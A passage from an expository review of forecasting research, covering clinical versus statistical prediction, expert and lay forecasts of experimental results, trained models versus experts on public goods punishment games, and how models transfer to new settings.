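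Dawes knew of one published study in which the judges had beaten their models. In it, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified about 74 percent of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified about 72 percent correctly. When Goldberg corrected the skewed distributions of some of the financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, 72 percent of the models beat their officers. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified about 80 percent of the firms correctly, but he seems to have picked that ratio after seeing the results, so the 80 percent is not out-of-sample.

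### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. In Grove and Meehl's version, a sociologist has an equation that gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going to the movies on a Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X has broken his leg and is in a hip cast, which makes 0.84 far too high. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including. But there are many different rare facts, and together they could affect a substantial share of cases.

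Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician's exceptions need scoring as well. Suppose a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no forecasts for 1,000 patients and disagree about 100 of them. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so the 100 disagreements decide which is more accurate. If clinicians were right in most of their disagreements with the formula, they would be more accurate overall. In most studies they are not, so they must be wrong at least as often as they are right when they depart from it. Clinicians tend to remember the patients they would have judged correctly when the formula was wrong, and forget those they would have misjudged when it was right.

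Grove and Meehl concede that this does not settle the matter, because most disagreements may have nothing to do with unusual facts. Suppose 80 of the 100 disagreements come from the clinician's inconsistency or poor weights, and she is right in 24 of them. The other 20 are broken legs, and she is right in 18. She is then right in 42 of the 100, 16 fewer than the formula. If she had overridden the formula only for the broken legs, she would have been right for 16 more patients than the formula. Studies that report only overall accuracy cannot distinguish this clinician from one who cannot recognize exceptions.

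Grove and Meehl therefore advise overriding a formula only rarely. A hip cast is easy to verify and everyone knows what it prevents, but facts about a person's character or family situation are seldom so clear. If the probability that Professor X will go out is 0.84, the odds are 5.25 to 1. To make staying home the better prediction, a new fact has to be more than 5.25 times as common among people who stay home as among similar people who go out. A hip cast easily passes this test, but looking tired at lunch probably does not.

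In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians' deliberate exceptions to a formula improve accuracy. The lens model offers some indirect evidence, since a judge who notices valid facts outside the formula should have a positive C. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, C averaged 0.03 when the experimenters supplied the cues and 0.13 when the judges had to find or assess them. In the second case, the judges were probably using some information that the researchers had not recorded. But C is an average over all cases, so a skill that mattered for one patient in a hundred would barely change it. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared (2004)*, an online notebook on this research, reports that formulas outperform even experts who have seen the formulas' results, apparently because the experts give too much weight to their own judgment.

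### Whether average scoring decides the winner

Recht calls the comparison a "rigged game". In his view, agreeing to score by averages already determines what kind of forecaster will win, which he calls metrical determinism. He objects that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no one records. He also worries that heavy use of formulas weakens professional skill.

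His argument shows that the best forecaster under average scoring behaves like a statistician, but not that a particular formula will beat a particular person. Clinicians can also learn the group rates and give them as their predictions, and in the recent medical reviews they ranked patients about as well as the models did.

Changing the loss does not help clinicians much either, because Recht's argument holds for any loss that researchers choose beforehand. If wrongly predicting success is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best forecast for the Joliet men with 10 or 11 points changes to "violation", since 0.28 × 4 is more than 0.72, but it still depends only on the group's rate. Critics objected that correlations ignore how some errors are more serious than others. Dawes replied that a university with a fixed number of places only needs to rank its applicants, and that for diagnoses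 the critics had never named a weighting of errors under which clinicians would do better. His reply is convincing for admissions, but for diagnoses it only shifts the burden of proof, because a correlation does not measure whether a forecaster's mistakes are the more serious kind.

Researchers can instead score the decisions that follow from a forecast. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions (2026)* criticizes medical researchers for treating prediction as an end in itself rather than a means of choosing treatments. As with the break-even points on a Murphy diagram, an error in the forecast then matters only if it leads to the wrong choice. A clinician whose forecasts are worse on average than a formula's could therefore make better decisions. But the score would still be an average, and someone could design a formula to do well on it. Someone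 could also design a formula to do well on the worst result for any group of patients, provided the researchers can write that scoring rule down.

Average accuracy matters even for a decision that a person will face only once. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent does not have an 80 percent chance of doing so, because he is certain either to offend or not to. Grove and Meehl respond with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and another with five. Anyone in his place would choose the revolver with one bullet.

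Individual cases deserve separate treatment when the harms of a decision differ from person to person. Two patients with the same 12 percent risk may reasonably choose differently if one dreads surgery and the other dreads the illness. A formula can estimate that risk, but using the same cutoff for both patients would be wrong for one of them. Recht's concern about unrecorded benefits is also strongest here, because a doctor's score can't include benefits that nobody measured.

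A forecast can also be accurate but unsuited to the decision at hand. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* endorses Sonja Starr's criticism of risk scores in criminal sentencing. The scores predict whether someone will offend again under current conditions, but a judge choosing a sentence needs to know how its length would affect that risk.

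## How well experts forecast experiments

Experts seldom write down their forecasts of treatment effects, so until recently there were few to compare with results. DellaVigna and Pope list a few small earlier efforts, including one from 2015 in which 25 faculty members and students answered questions about 15 experiments by Britain's Nudge Unit. Their own survey on the key-pressing experiment was much larger, and they recorded enough about each forecaster to test which kinds of expertise matter for accuracy.

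### The key-pressing survey

DellaVigna and Pope began with a list of more than 600 people, mostly speakers and participants at conferences on behavioral economics and decision-making. In July 2015 they invited the 314 who had some connection to at least one of them, and 208 returned a full set of forecasts. The experts read the same task description as the workers, could try the task themselves, and saw the average scores of three groups. They then forecast the average for each of the other 15 groups by setting a slider between 1,000 and 2,500 points.

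Nine of these groups could earn a bonus for their scores. Some had an ordinary piece rate, while others had a bonus that came weeks later, came only with a certain probability, or was framed in the instructions as a gain or a loss. In the other six groups, the workers' own pay did not depend on their scores. Some groups earned money for a charity, one received a gift, and the rest read a motivating message, such as a comparison with other workers.

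The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by 93 points on average, about 5 percent of a typical score. They also correctly ranked the six groups without performance pay. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of them. For a single treatment, 37 percent of experts typically came closer than the average forecast did, but these were seldom the same experts from one treatment to the next. The average forecast of five randomly drawn experts missed by 114 points and that of 20 experts by 99, so averaging just a few forecasts gives most of the improvement.

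The straight-line rule that Bowen tested on this experiment had a mean squared error of 34,639 and beat individual economists. The economists' average forecast was off by more than 200 points only for the treatment that paid 1 cent per 1,000 points. Given that and its average error, its mean squared error was at most about 19,000. An agency might therefore do better with the straight line than with one economist's forecast, but it should use the average if it consults all of them.

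In *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann and colleagues tested how well social scientists forecast trends instead of experiments. They ran two tournaments in which teams made monthly forecasts of measures such as life satisfaction and political polarization. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models.

### Which experts did better

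DellaVigna and Pope looked for experts who could match the group's average on their own. They compared forecasters on several kinds of expertise:

| Kind of expertise | Link with the accuracy of individual forecasts |
|---|---|
| Academic rank | Assistant professors were, if anything, more accurate than associate and full professors |
| Citations | The least-cited third of experts had the smallest errors |
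| Field | Behavioral economists did no better than other economists and perhaps slightly better than psychologists |
| Having written a paper on the treatment's topic | No gain, and the data rule out an improvement of even 8 points |
| Having used the same online marketplace for research | No difference |

Differences in general ability can't explain the result for papers, which is the most surprising, because DellaVigna and Pope compared each expert's forecasts on topics they had written about with the same expert's forecasts on other topics. The negative link between citations and accuracy is less certain, because it was statistically significant on its own but not when they considered rank, citations and field together. Eminent researchers did not finish the survey faster than others, which suggests they did not rush. The 147 economics PhD students who took the survey forecast at least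 as well as the professors.

The experts did not foresee any of this. When the survey asked them how accurate various groups would be, they expected highly cited researchers to do better and PhD students to do worse.

How well someone had done on another question predicted their accuracy much better. Among students and online workers, those who came 100 points closer on one simple question about pay were about 30 points closer on the other treatments. Among the experts, the difference was only 9 points. DellaVigna and Pope used this measure, along with confidence and signs of effort, to pick out the forecasters who should be most accurate, then tested them on forecasts not used in the selection. The top fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students had errors 15 percent smaller than the experts', and the best online workers matched the experts. Selecting among the experts themselves improved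 accuracy less, probably because they differ less from one another in skill.

### Levels and rankings

The survey also went to 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers. The undergraduates' errors were somewhat larger than the experts', and the MBA students' errors were larger by a statistically significant margin. The online workers were much less accurate, and their average error of 272 points was larger than that of random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200.

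Yet all these groups ranked the treatments about equally well. The typical individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking, whether that person was a professor or an online worker. If forecasts and results are roughly normally distributed, such a person would put a random pair of treatments in the right order about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that 65 percent of 863 academic experts correctly identified which of two policies would have the larger effect in field experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The average forecast of 30 experts was right 86 percent of the time. In the key-pressing experiment, the online workers' average forecast ranked the treatments better than the experts' did, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.83.

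Someone can rank the treatments well and still forecast their scores badly by getting the overall level wrong. A person who forecasts every score 200 points too low will rank the treatments perfectly but have a mean squared error of 40,000. A quarter of the online workers made forecasts that were at least 200 points too low on average, but almost none of the experts did.

Everyone in this experiment saw the same three averages, and the experts were better mainly at judging where an unfamiliar motive would fall on that scale. Laypeople ranked the motives by effectiveness about as well as the experts did. A city choosing the best of several programs could probably ask a large group of ordinary people, but a researcher who needs to know how large an effect will be has more reason to ask experts.

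Part of the gap could instead reflect effort. The experts took 21 minutes on average and 44 percent tried the task, while the online workers spent less time and none clicked on the trial. DellaVigna and Pope tested this by recruiting another group of online workers and offering each up to $5 for accuracy, instead of a small chance of winning up to $100. The stronger incentive did not make their forecasts more accurate.

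The German study *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (2026) tested the idea about magnitude more directly. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 other adults to predict the results of a survey experiment on school spending. In the control group, 77 percent of respondents wanted spending to rise. The professors predicted 65 percent on average, and laypeople who received no help predicted 47 percent.

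Grewenig and colleagues told some of the laypeople that 78 percent of respondents in a similar 2019 survey had supported higher spending, but this raised their average forecast only to 53 percent. Repeating the 2019 figure would have given an error of one point, compared with the professors' 12. Most of these laypeople did not make full use of the figure, so a lack of information about the usual level explains only part of the laypeople's error. In their written explanations, 57 percent of laypeople said they had relied on intuition, while 48 percent of the professors described reasoning their way to an answer.

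The professors also predicted treatment effects more accurately, so their advantage went beyond levels. An error that is the same for every group cancels out of a treatment effect. This conflicts with the key-pressing experiment, where laypeople understood the differences between treatments well enough to rank them. However, the German experiment is a much narrower test of that skill because it had only two treatments, both concerning information about current spending. The studies agree on specialization, as professors who worked on the economics of education also had little or no advantage over other economists.

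Grewenig and colleagues also found that offering laypeople one euro for a correct answer made their forecasts more accurate. The online workers in the key-pressing study already had a chance of a prize before DellaVigna and Pope raised the reward, while the Germans in the comparison group were offered nothing, so having some reward may matter more than its size.

### One hundred projects

The key-pressing results come from a single experiment, so researchers need forecasts for many different studies to find out whether they hold more widely. Collecting these is one purpose of the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post short surveys about studies whose results are not yet known, and anyone who registers can forecast the results. In 2024 the topics included monthly cash payments in Illinois, psychological support for mothers in Nigeria, and punishment in public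 goods games.

DellaVigna and Vivalt, who run the Social Science Prediction Platform, analyzed all 100 projects posted there between 2020 and 2024. According to the platform, more than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts for these projects. Only 66 of the projects have results to score the forecasts against.

Forecasters on the platform overestimated treatment effects on average, but the key-pressing experts underestimated how much the treatments differed. A regression of their average forecasts on the actual scores has a slope of 0.53. Together with the correlation of 0.77, this implies that their forecasts were only about two-thirds as spread out as the results. One likely reason is that the experts had seen the scores of workers with no bonus and with a large one, which set limits on what was plausible. Forecasters on the platform often have no such guide to how strongly people will respond.

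The results on expertise are similar to those from the key-pressing experiment. Academics were more accurate than non-academics, though DellaVigna and Vivalt called the margin slight in the first version of their paper. Expertise in a study's field did not help. Some forecasters were consistently better than others across studies. People who answered many surveys were not generally more accurate, but members of a paid panel were.

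In the key-pressing survey, the students and online workers who expected more of their forecasts to land within 100 points of the truth had smaller errors. On the platform, however, more confident people were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) explained on the social network Bluesky that the platform follows the same people across studies, which showed that overconfident forecasters were driving the result. Forecasters' past errors are therefore a safer guide than their confidence, since giving more weight to confident answers would favor some of the worst forecasters.

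### Correcting the forecasts

DellaVigna and Vivalt use these findings to improve forecasts, shrinking them to correct for overestimation and giving more weight to those likely to be accurate. The improved forecasts help researchers plan experiments, because the number of participants a study needs depends heavily on the size of the effect it is meant to detect.

Suppose two people forecast effects of 0.20 and 0.40 SD for a new program. A simple average gives 0.30. If the second person's past errors have typically been twice as large as the first's, and their errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one divided by the squared error. The first forecast then gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted average is 0.24. If similar programs have had an average effect of 0.10, and past results have typically fallen about halfway between the forecast and that average,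 the corrected forecast is 0.17.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d SD at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment needs about 15.7/d² people in each group. A team that believes the simple average of 0.30 would recruit about 175 people per group. If the true effect is 0.17, this experiment has only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it, and the team might well conclude that a useful program does nothing. Using the corrected forecast, the team would recruit about 540 people per group. If it can't afford that many, it learns this before spending any money and can test something else.

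The weights and the amount of shrinkage both have to be estimated from earlier studies. The Social Science Prediction Platform can do this better than most research teams because it has results for dozens of projects and can track individual forecasters across them. Its leaderboard ranks people by their average absolute error in SD units, but only after they have made at least ten numeric forecasts with known results across at least five studies. A newcomer's forecast can be shrunk, but there is no record from which to estimate its weight.

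### Volunteers, short surveys and chosen studies

The platform's forecasters are mostly volunteers, and nobody knows how well the experts who did not take part would have forecast. The key-pressing survey has a milder version of this problem. About two-thirds of the invited experts took part, but DellaVigna and Pope had invited only people they had some connection with.

The surveys are also short. Most of those in the platform's newsletters take 5 to 20 minutes, which is little time to think about a cash grant program in Iraq or a tax experiment in Uganda. An adviser whose reputation depended on the answer would presumably look up earlier studies first. These error rates may therefore reflect quick opinions more than the best forecasts experts could give.

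Few forecasters have much to gain from being right. In one newsletter from late 2024, two of the six open surveys offered extra money. The paid panel did better, possibly because of the pay, but its members had also applied to join and agreed to answer surveys regularly, so they probably differed from other users in other ways too. The two experiments that offered laypeople rewards had conflicting results, and neither tested experts.

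Researchers also decide whether to post a study and which of its results to ask about. They may prefer studies whose outcome seems hard to guess, which would make forecasters look worse than they are, or studies they expect to succeed. If disappointing studies take longer to finish or report, the 66 projects that can be scored have larger effects than the 34 without results, and forecasters overestimate effects by more than the data show. Two foundations now invite the researchers they fund to post surveys, and the *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to do so when it accepts a study before the results are in. This should bring in a wider range of studies, though posting is still voluntary.

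A survey's format can also affect the answers. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) randomly varied the format of surveys about three planned studies. It made little difference whether people typed a number or moved a slider, or whether they answered in SD units or the original ones. But people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range, so some of the overestimation in other surveys may come from the slider. In the key-pressing survey, a research assistant who could see the results had checked that the slider's ends were at least 200 points beyond every group's average, so its range of 1,000 to 2,500 ruled out many wrong answers.

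## Models trained on past experiments against experts

A trained model needs many earlier results in comparable form, whereas an expert can forecast an experiment after reading a handful of earlier studies, or none. Published studies seldom provide comparable results, because research teams recruit different people, pay them differently and change several details at once. Mohammed Alsobay, David Rand, Duncan Watts and Abdullah Almaatouq therefore produced their own for *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They ran hundreds of versions of one cooperation game, fitted models to one set of versions, and compared the models' predictions with those of 553 people on a second set.

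### The game and the forecasting task

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives coins and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, whatever they put in. Suppose four players have 20 coins each and the multiplier is 1.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 coins, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if one player keeps her coins while the other three contribute all of theirs, she ends up with 44 and they end up with 24 each. Each coin contributed returns only 0.4 coins to the contributor, so a player always earns more by keeping it, even though this reduces the group's total.

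Punishment lets players spend coins to take coins away from others. If the three contributors spend 2 coins each, and every coin spent takes 3 from the free-rider, her earnings drop from 44 to 26 coins and theirs drop from 24 to 22. The group's total falls from 116 to 92. Researchers measure this loss by efficiency, the group's earnings as a share of what full cooperation would have earned (128 coins here). Efficiency falls from 91 to 72 percent. Punishment benefits the group only if it, or the threat of it, raises contributions enough to cover these losses.

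Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of the game:

| Aspect | Features and their range |
|---|---|
| Size and length | Players (2 to 20); rounds (1 to 30); whether players know how many rounds remain |
| Contributions | Any amount, or all or nothing; whether coins start in the player's pocket or in the pot; return per coin (0.06 to 0.70) |
| Information | Whether players can chat; whether they see each other's earnings; whether they learn who punished whom |
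| Punishment and reward | Whether players can punish; price of one unit (1 to 4 coins); coins taken per coin spent (1 to 4); whether players can reward; coins granted per coin spent (0.5 to 1.5) |

In the learning wave, they picked 320 conditions with a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly over a space of possibilities. One group played each condition. They preferred many designs to many repetitions because, with a fixed number of games, they could learn more about how the features combine. After they discarded games with technical faults or too few players, 150 pairs remained in which one group had played a design with punishment and another the same design without it.

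For the validation wave, they drew 20 new designs at random from the same ranges, and 8 to 12 groups played each one with punishment and about as many without. The effect of punishment varied widely, lowering efficiency by 44 percent in one design and raising it by 29 percent in another. This measure of efficiency also accounts for what a group earns when nobody contributes.

The task was to predict the average efficiency of groups with punishment from the design and the average efficiency of groups playing the same design without punishment. An organization considering a change is in roughly the same position, since it can see how it performs now.

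### Five models and two crowds

Ordinary regression, the simplest of the five trained models, multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. It cannot represent interactions, such as longer games making punishment more useful only when players can chat. The elastic net, also a regression, can represent them because Alsobay and colleagues gave it the product of every pair of features as well as the features themselves. With 12 usable design features and the result without punishment, it has about 90 coefficients to estimate from 150 cases. An ordinary regression with that many coefficients would mostly fit noise.

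The elastic net controls this by adding two penalties to the squared error. One is proportional to the size of each coefficient and the other to its square. When the predictors are on a common scale and unrelated to each other, the effect on an ordinary coefficient b is simple:

new coefficient = (|b| − λ₁) / (1 + λ₂), with the sign of b, or zero if |b| is below λ₁

With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.25, a coefficient of 5 shrinks to 3.2 and a coefficient of 0.8 becomes zero. The model therefore keeps the strongest patterns in weakened form and drops the rest. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalties by testing how well a model fitted to nine tenths of the learning data predicts the remaining tenth, for each tenth in turn.

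The other three models are more flexible. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions about their features. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The third is a small neural network.

The human forecasters were 53 academics and 500 online workers. The researchers were able to invite 71 people from a list of those who had published on public goods games, but only six took part. The other 47 academics were general users of the Social Science Prediction Platform. The table gives errors in percentage points of efficiency. The R² compares each forecaster with a baseline that always predicts the average efficiency of the punishment games in the learning wave.

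| Forecaster | RMSE in cross-validation | RMSE on the 20 new experiments | R² on the new experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 12.94 | 4.52 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary regression | 13.16 | 5.22 | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 12.56 | 5.40 | 0.33 |
| Neural network | 12.53 | 5.80 | 0.23 |
| XGBoost | 12.95 | 6.33 | 0.08 |
| Average of 500 laypeople | | 6.44 | 0.05 |
| Average of 53 experts | | 6.53 | 0.02 |
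| Baseline | | 6.61 | 0 |
| Prediction of no effect | | 7.13 | −0.16 |

The errors in cross-validation are almost three times the elastic net's error on the new experiments, although models usually do worse on new data. Each learning result came from a single group, while each validation result is an average of about ten groups, which reduces the random error to about a third. Much of the error in the learning data was therefore random. Some random error remains in the averages too, so the elastic net's completeness, its share of the achievable improvement, is higher than 0.53.

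### How firm the lead is

The elastic net's RMSE was 2.01 points lower than that of the experts' average forecast, but the bootstrap interval for this gap (−0.10 to 3.71) just includes zero. Alsobay and colleagues nonetheless write that the model outperformed the experts.

The interval is also somewhat too favorable to the model, because it is calculated as if the elastic net had been the only candidate. The researchers registered predictions from five models, and the elastic net became the headline result because it did best on the test. Cross-validation on the learning data would have favored the neural network, which beat the experts' average by 0.73 points. But the differences in cross-validation were tiny, so a careful researcher might have picked any of the five.

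The neural network's result was fragile as well. The same fitting procedure, run on the same computer with a newer version of its operating system, chose different settings and had an error of 5.07 on the new experiments. Under a stricter rule for discarding games that lost players, the network's error was 8.48. The elastic net's error rose only from 4.52 to 4.66 under that rule, and this stability is a better reason to trust it than its first-place ranking.

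The timing of the registration was not ideal either, because the researchers registered the models' predictions after running the validation games. They did so because the models needed the results without punishment as an input. They registered the predictions before collecting any human forecasts, but concede that registering the fitting procedure in advance would have been stricter.

They also scored each person by calculating how many standard deviations their squared error was above or below the mean for each experiment, then averaging across experiments. This accounts for some people skipping the harder questions. Lower scores are better, and none of the 553 people beat the elastic net's −0.336, though the best layperson scored −0.334. The best score among 500 laypeople reflects luck as well as perhaps skill, so the near-tie does not mean that a talented amateur could match the model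 next time.

XGBoost, the worst of the five models, beat 97 percent of the individuals, but its lead over the two crowd averages was 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is negligible on a test of this size. Individual forecasts scatter widely, and averaging removes much of the scatter. For an organization that can ask 50 people, their average is therefore a better benchmark for a model than their individual forecasts.

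The academics did no better than the online workers, just as having written about a topic did not improve forecasts of it in the key-pressing experiment. However, the sample included only six specialists, too few to show much about how well people who know these games can predict results. The researchers did not pay the academics for accuracy, and the typical academic spent 29 seconds on each forecast. The online workers could earn up to $10 on top of a flat $2. Around 40 percent of the workers who opened the task returned it, so those who stayed were probably more willing than most to work through a page of rules.

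Alsobay and colleagues conclude that people struggle to combine many factors in their heads. Their results fit this, but ordinary regression, which only adds up separate effects, had an R² of 0.38, so most of the models' advantage did not depend on interactions. The forecasters may not have known how much each feature matters. Scrambling the chat feature in the test data raised the elastic net's error by 60 percent, compared with 18 percent for the next most important feature, where the coins start. Scrambling the price and strength of punishment, which earlier studies had examined at length, made almost no difference. An expert who gave those two features a lot of weight would have predicted badly even if they had combined all the factors without error.

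### Who had the learning data

The forecasters received an explanation of the game and, for each design, a table of its features and the result without punishment. The models were trained on all 150 learning results, which the forecasters did not see. Those results came from games with the same screens and payment scheme and almost the same pool of participants.

The baseline also came from the learning data, so the experts' R² of 0.02 means that, without access to the learning wave, they did about as well as someone who knew its average. Predicting no effect would be a fairer baseline for them, since it uses only information they had. Against that baseline, R² is 0.16 for the experts' average prediction, 0.18 for the laypeople's and 0.60 for the elastic net. People had some idea of what punishment does, though the elastic net predicted much better.

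When studies of clinicians and formulas departed from Meehl's requirement of equal facts, they mostly gave the clinicians more information, but here each side had information the other lacked. The experts could draw on whatever they remembered of a literature of more than 2,500 papers, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), a press release for the study's publication in *Science*. Half of the laypeople had played in one group's game during one of the two waves, possibly in a design they were later asked to forecast.

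To compare experts and models on equal information, researchers could give the forecasters the results of the learning games. Forecasters can't absorb a 150-row table in 20 minutes, so they would need a summary, such as the average result with and without chat, or a training round in which they forecast some of the learning games and see the answers. This might not help much, since laypeople in the German study of school spending who learned the result of a similar earlier survey made only partial use of it.

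Another way is to train the model on less data. Gao and colleagues calculate an "equivalent sample size" for language models, and the same measure could be calculated for experts. Researchers could refit the elastic net to subsets of the learning pairs, such as 10, 20 or 50, and find how many it needs to match the experts' error of 6.53. The experts' knowledge would be worth a good deal if the model needed 100 pairs, but very little if it needed 15.

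In the key-pressing experiment, where information was more equal, Bowen's straight line did not beat the experts' average forecast. This suggests that some of the elastic net's lead over the crowds comes from its data.

The unequal comparison may still be the relevant one for someone choosing between asking experts and running a learning wave. The model predicts well because of the learning wave, which took 3,618 paid participants. If the decision concerns only one experiment, running that experiment would be cheaper.

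### Transfer to a new setting

The 20 test designs came from the same ranges as the learning designs, so the models only had to interpolate between games in their training data. The players also came from the same kind of online panel, limited to the United States, Britain and Canada. Alsobay and colleagues say their results are probably optimistic for these reasons, for both the models and the experts. Almaatouq told MIT Sloan that there is "a large gap" between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling, and that a policymaker should run such a set of experiments in the setting they want to study.

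Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, developed a way to measure what happens when a model crosses such a gap. They start with data from several domains, which might be countries, research papers or groups of participants. They fit a model to one domain and calculate its average loss in another. This is the transfer error, and two ratios help to interpret it:

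- Normalized transfer error divides it by the lowest error that any of the methods under study reaches when fitted to the new domain itself. A value of 1 means that the transferred model does as well as the best local fit.
- Transfer deterioration divides it by the same method's own error when fitted to the new domain. A high value means that collecting local data and refitting would be worthwhile.

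Andrews and colleagues applied this to 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Like the Zurich students, these participants had put a value on gambles. The researchers compared two economic models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two flexible algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from similar past cases.

When trained and tested on the same group of participants, both algorithms had lower errors than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's. Each method was then trained on one group and tested on another, for every possible pair. In the middle 90 percent of pairs, the normalized transfer error, which expresses the error as a multiple of the best achievable, ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

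These ranges also work as forecasts for a 45th group. The probability that its error falls inside the range is at least 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1, or about 82 percent. This is lower than 90 percent because the range is based only on the earlier groups. The guarantee assumes that the new group is a random draw from the same source as the earlier ones, which a policymaker with an unusual population can't take for granted. The researchers give weaker guarantees for cases where this assumption fails.

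The flexible algorithms had trouble transferring because they faced new gambles, rather than because they had picked up quirks of the people they were trained on. Andrews and colleagues tested this with 30 groups from a single paper, almost all of which had judged the same 27 gambles. The algorithms then transferred as well as the economic models, even though the people came from different countries.

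They explain this with a small example. One group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility, which has one adjustable number for the degree of risk aversion, can match this exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every gamble. If a second group values the same gamble at $4, both methods are wrong by $1. A third group faces a gamble that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, for a squared error of 64.

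The pattern in the real data is similar. In three of the groups, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities changed. Andrews and colleagues estimate that a random forest trained on one of these groups has about 5.5 times the error of prospect theory on a new group, compared with 1.4 times when trained on one of the other groups. Training on three groups at a time narrowed the gap between the methods.

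Researchers predicting the result of a new cooperation experiment should therefore check whether the game lies within the range of games the model was trained on. A random forest trained on groups of up to 20 players will predict much the same result for a group of 50 as for an otherwise identical group of 20. A linear regression will extend its straight line to 50, which could be more accurate or much less accurate, depending on whether the trend continues past 20. An economic theory has an advantage only if the structure it assumes also holds in the new setting. Liang cites one policy example, in which structural economic models gave better recommendations for cash transfers in new places than flexible algorithms did, but she adds that more evidence is needed to know how widely this applies.

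### When past experiments are no help

With too few earlier experiments, a trained model will predict less accurately than a simple average of their results. When the predictors roughly follow a normal distribution, an ordinary regression with p predictors and n earlier experiments can be expected to beat that average only if the predictors, with perfectly known coefficients, would explain more than p/(n − 2) of the variation. With the 13 predictors of the punishment study and 150 cases, the threshold is about 9 percent. With 20 cases it is 72 percent, which hardly any set of predictors in social science achieves. Adding all the interactions to an unpenalized regression would raise the threshold for 150 cases to about 61 percent. Penalties such as the elastic net's lower the threshold, but when data are very scarce they shrink the model's predictions almost to the average.

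A small pilot study can predict results less accurately than a forecast of no effect. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Tommaso Batistoni and colleagues trained language models on a fifth of the data from two vaccination trials and tested them on about three-fifths. In the Ghanaian trial, the training part covered only ten or eleven villages per group. There, a large cash payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 percentage points, but in the test part vaccination rose by 11.2 points. Using the training estimates to forecast the effects of the three treatments gave an RMSE of 11.9 points, compared with 10.2 for predicting no effect.

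Batistoni and colleagues also trained the models on other people's studies, using 87,680 records from eight vaccination experiments and six surveys. Four such models predicted that a 200-krona payment in the Swedish trial would have an effect of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points, and the actual effect was 4.7. Over all five Swedish treatments, their RMSE was between 8.0 and 19.1 points, compared with 2.3 for predicting no effect. The small number of experiments matters more here than the large number of records.

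Prediction is much easier when a model has trained on closely related conditions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) held out a quarter of the conditions and trained a language model on the rest, including other conditions from the same studies. This training improved the model's estimates of the distribution of people's answers by 71 percent. The punishment study also tested near transfer, since it drew its new designs at random.

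If a treatment is unlike anything in the data, the model has no basis for a forecast beyond its assumptions. The punishment models could not forecast what would happen if players could expel a free-rider, because no column in their data describes expulsion. *ICare-DT* (2026), a study of forecasts for intensive care patients, tested this problem by building known treatment effects into the data and having models predict the effect of a regime that no patient had received. None of the standard learning methods beat a prediction of zero. Two of them predicted to some extent which patients would respond more, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.31 with the true effects, but their predictions were 2.4 to 2.7 times too spread out. A model given the correct structure of the treatment response reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.65, as did a simple linear model with the same structure. In real use, forecasters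 would have to know that structure beforehand.

An expert can always offer a forecast for an untried treatment, though it may be inaccurate, whereas a trained model often can't offer one. In the key-pressing experiment, experts' forecasts were far more accurate than forecasts derived from earlier papers, but the experts had seen the results of three groups.

Few studies have yet tested trained models and experts on the same new experiments. One of the nearest recent equivalents, Dooskin's *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), found no skill in either. It covers A/B tests, in which a website randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page. Dooskin's company sells forecasts of such tests, so his findings deserve some caution, though most are unfavorable to his own product. He scored forecasts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.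 A rule that predicted each winner from how the same type of change had done in other tests scored 0.015 on 279 tests (interval −0.098 to 0.131). In a separate exercise, 15 experts scored about 0, although they agreed with one another quite strongly (0.53).

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because the new version of the page had won 76 percent of the tests with a recorded winner, so always choosing it would look accurate but be useless for making decisions. The records were also poor, since 44 percent of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant difference, and that noise may hide some predictive skill. But the collection contained hundreds of past experiments, far more than the 150 pairs in the punishment study, and the type of change still predicted almost nothing. Dooskin found that the same type of change often won on one site and lost on another,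 so a model would need to account for the features of a site that make the difference, and nobody had varied those systematically.

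## Language models as forecasters of treatment effects

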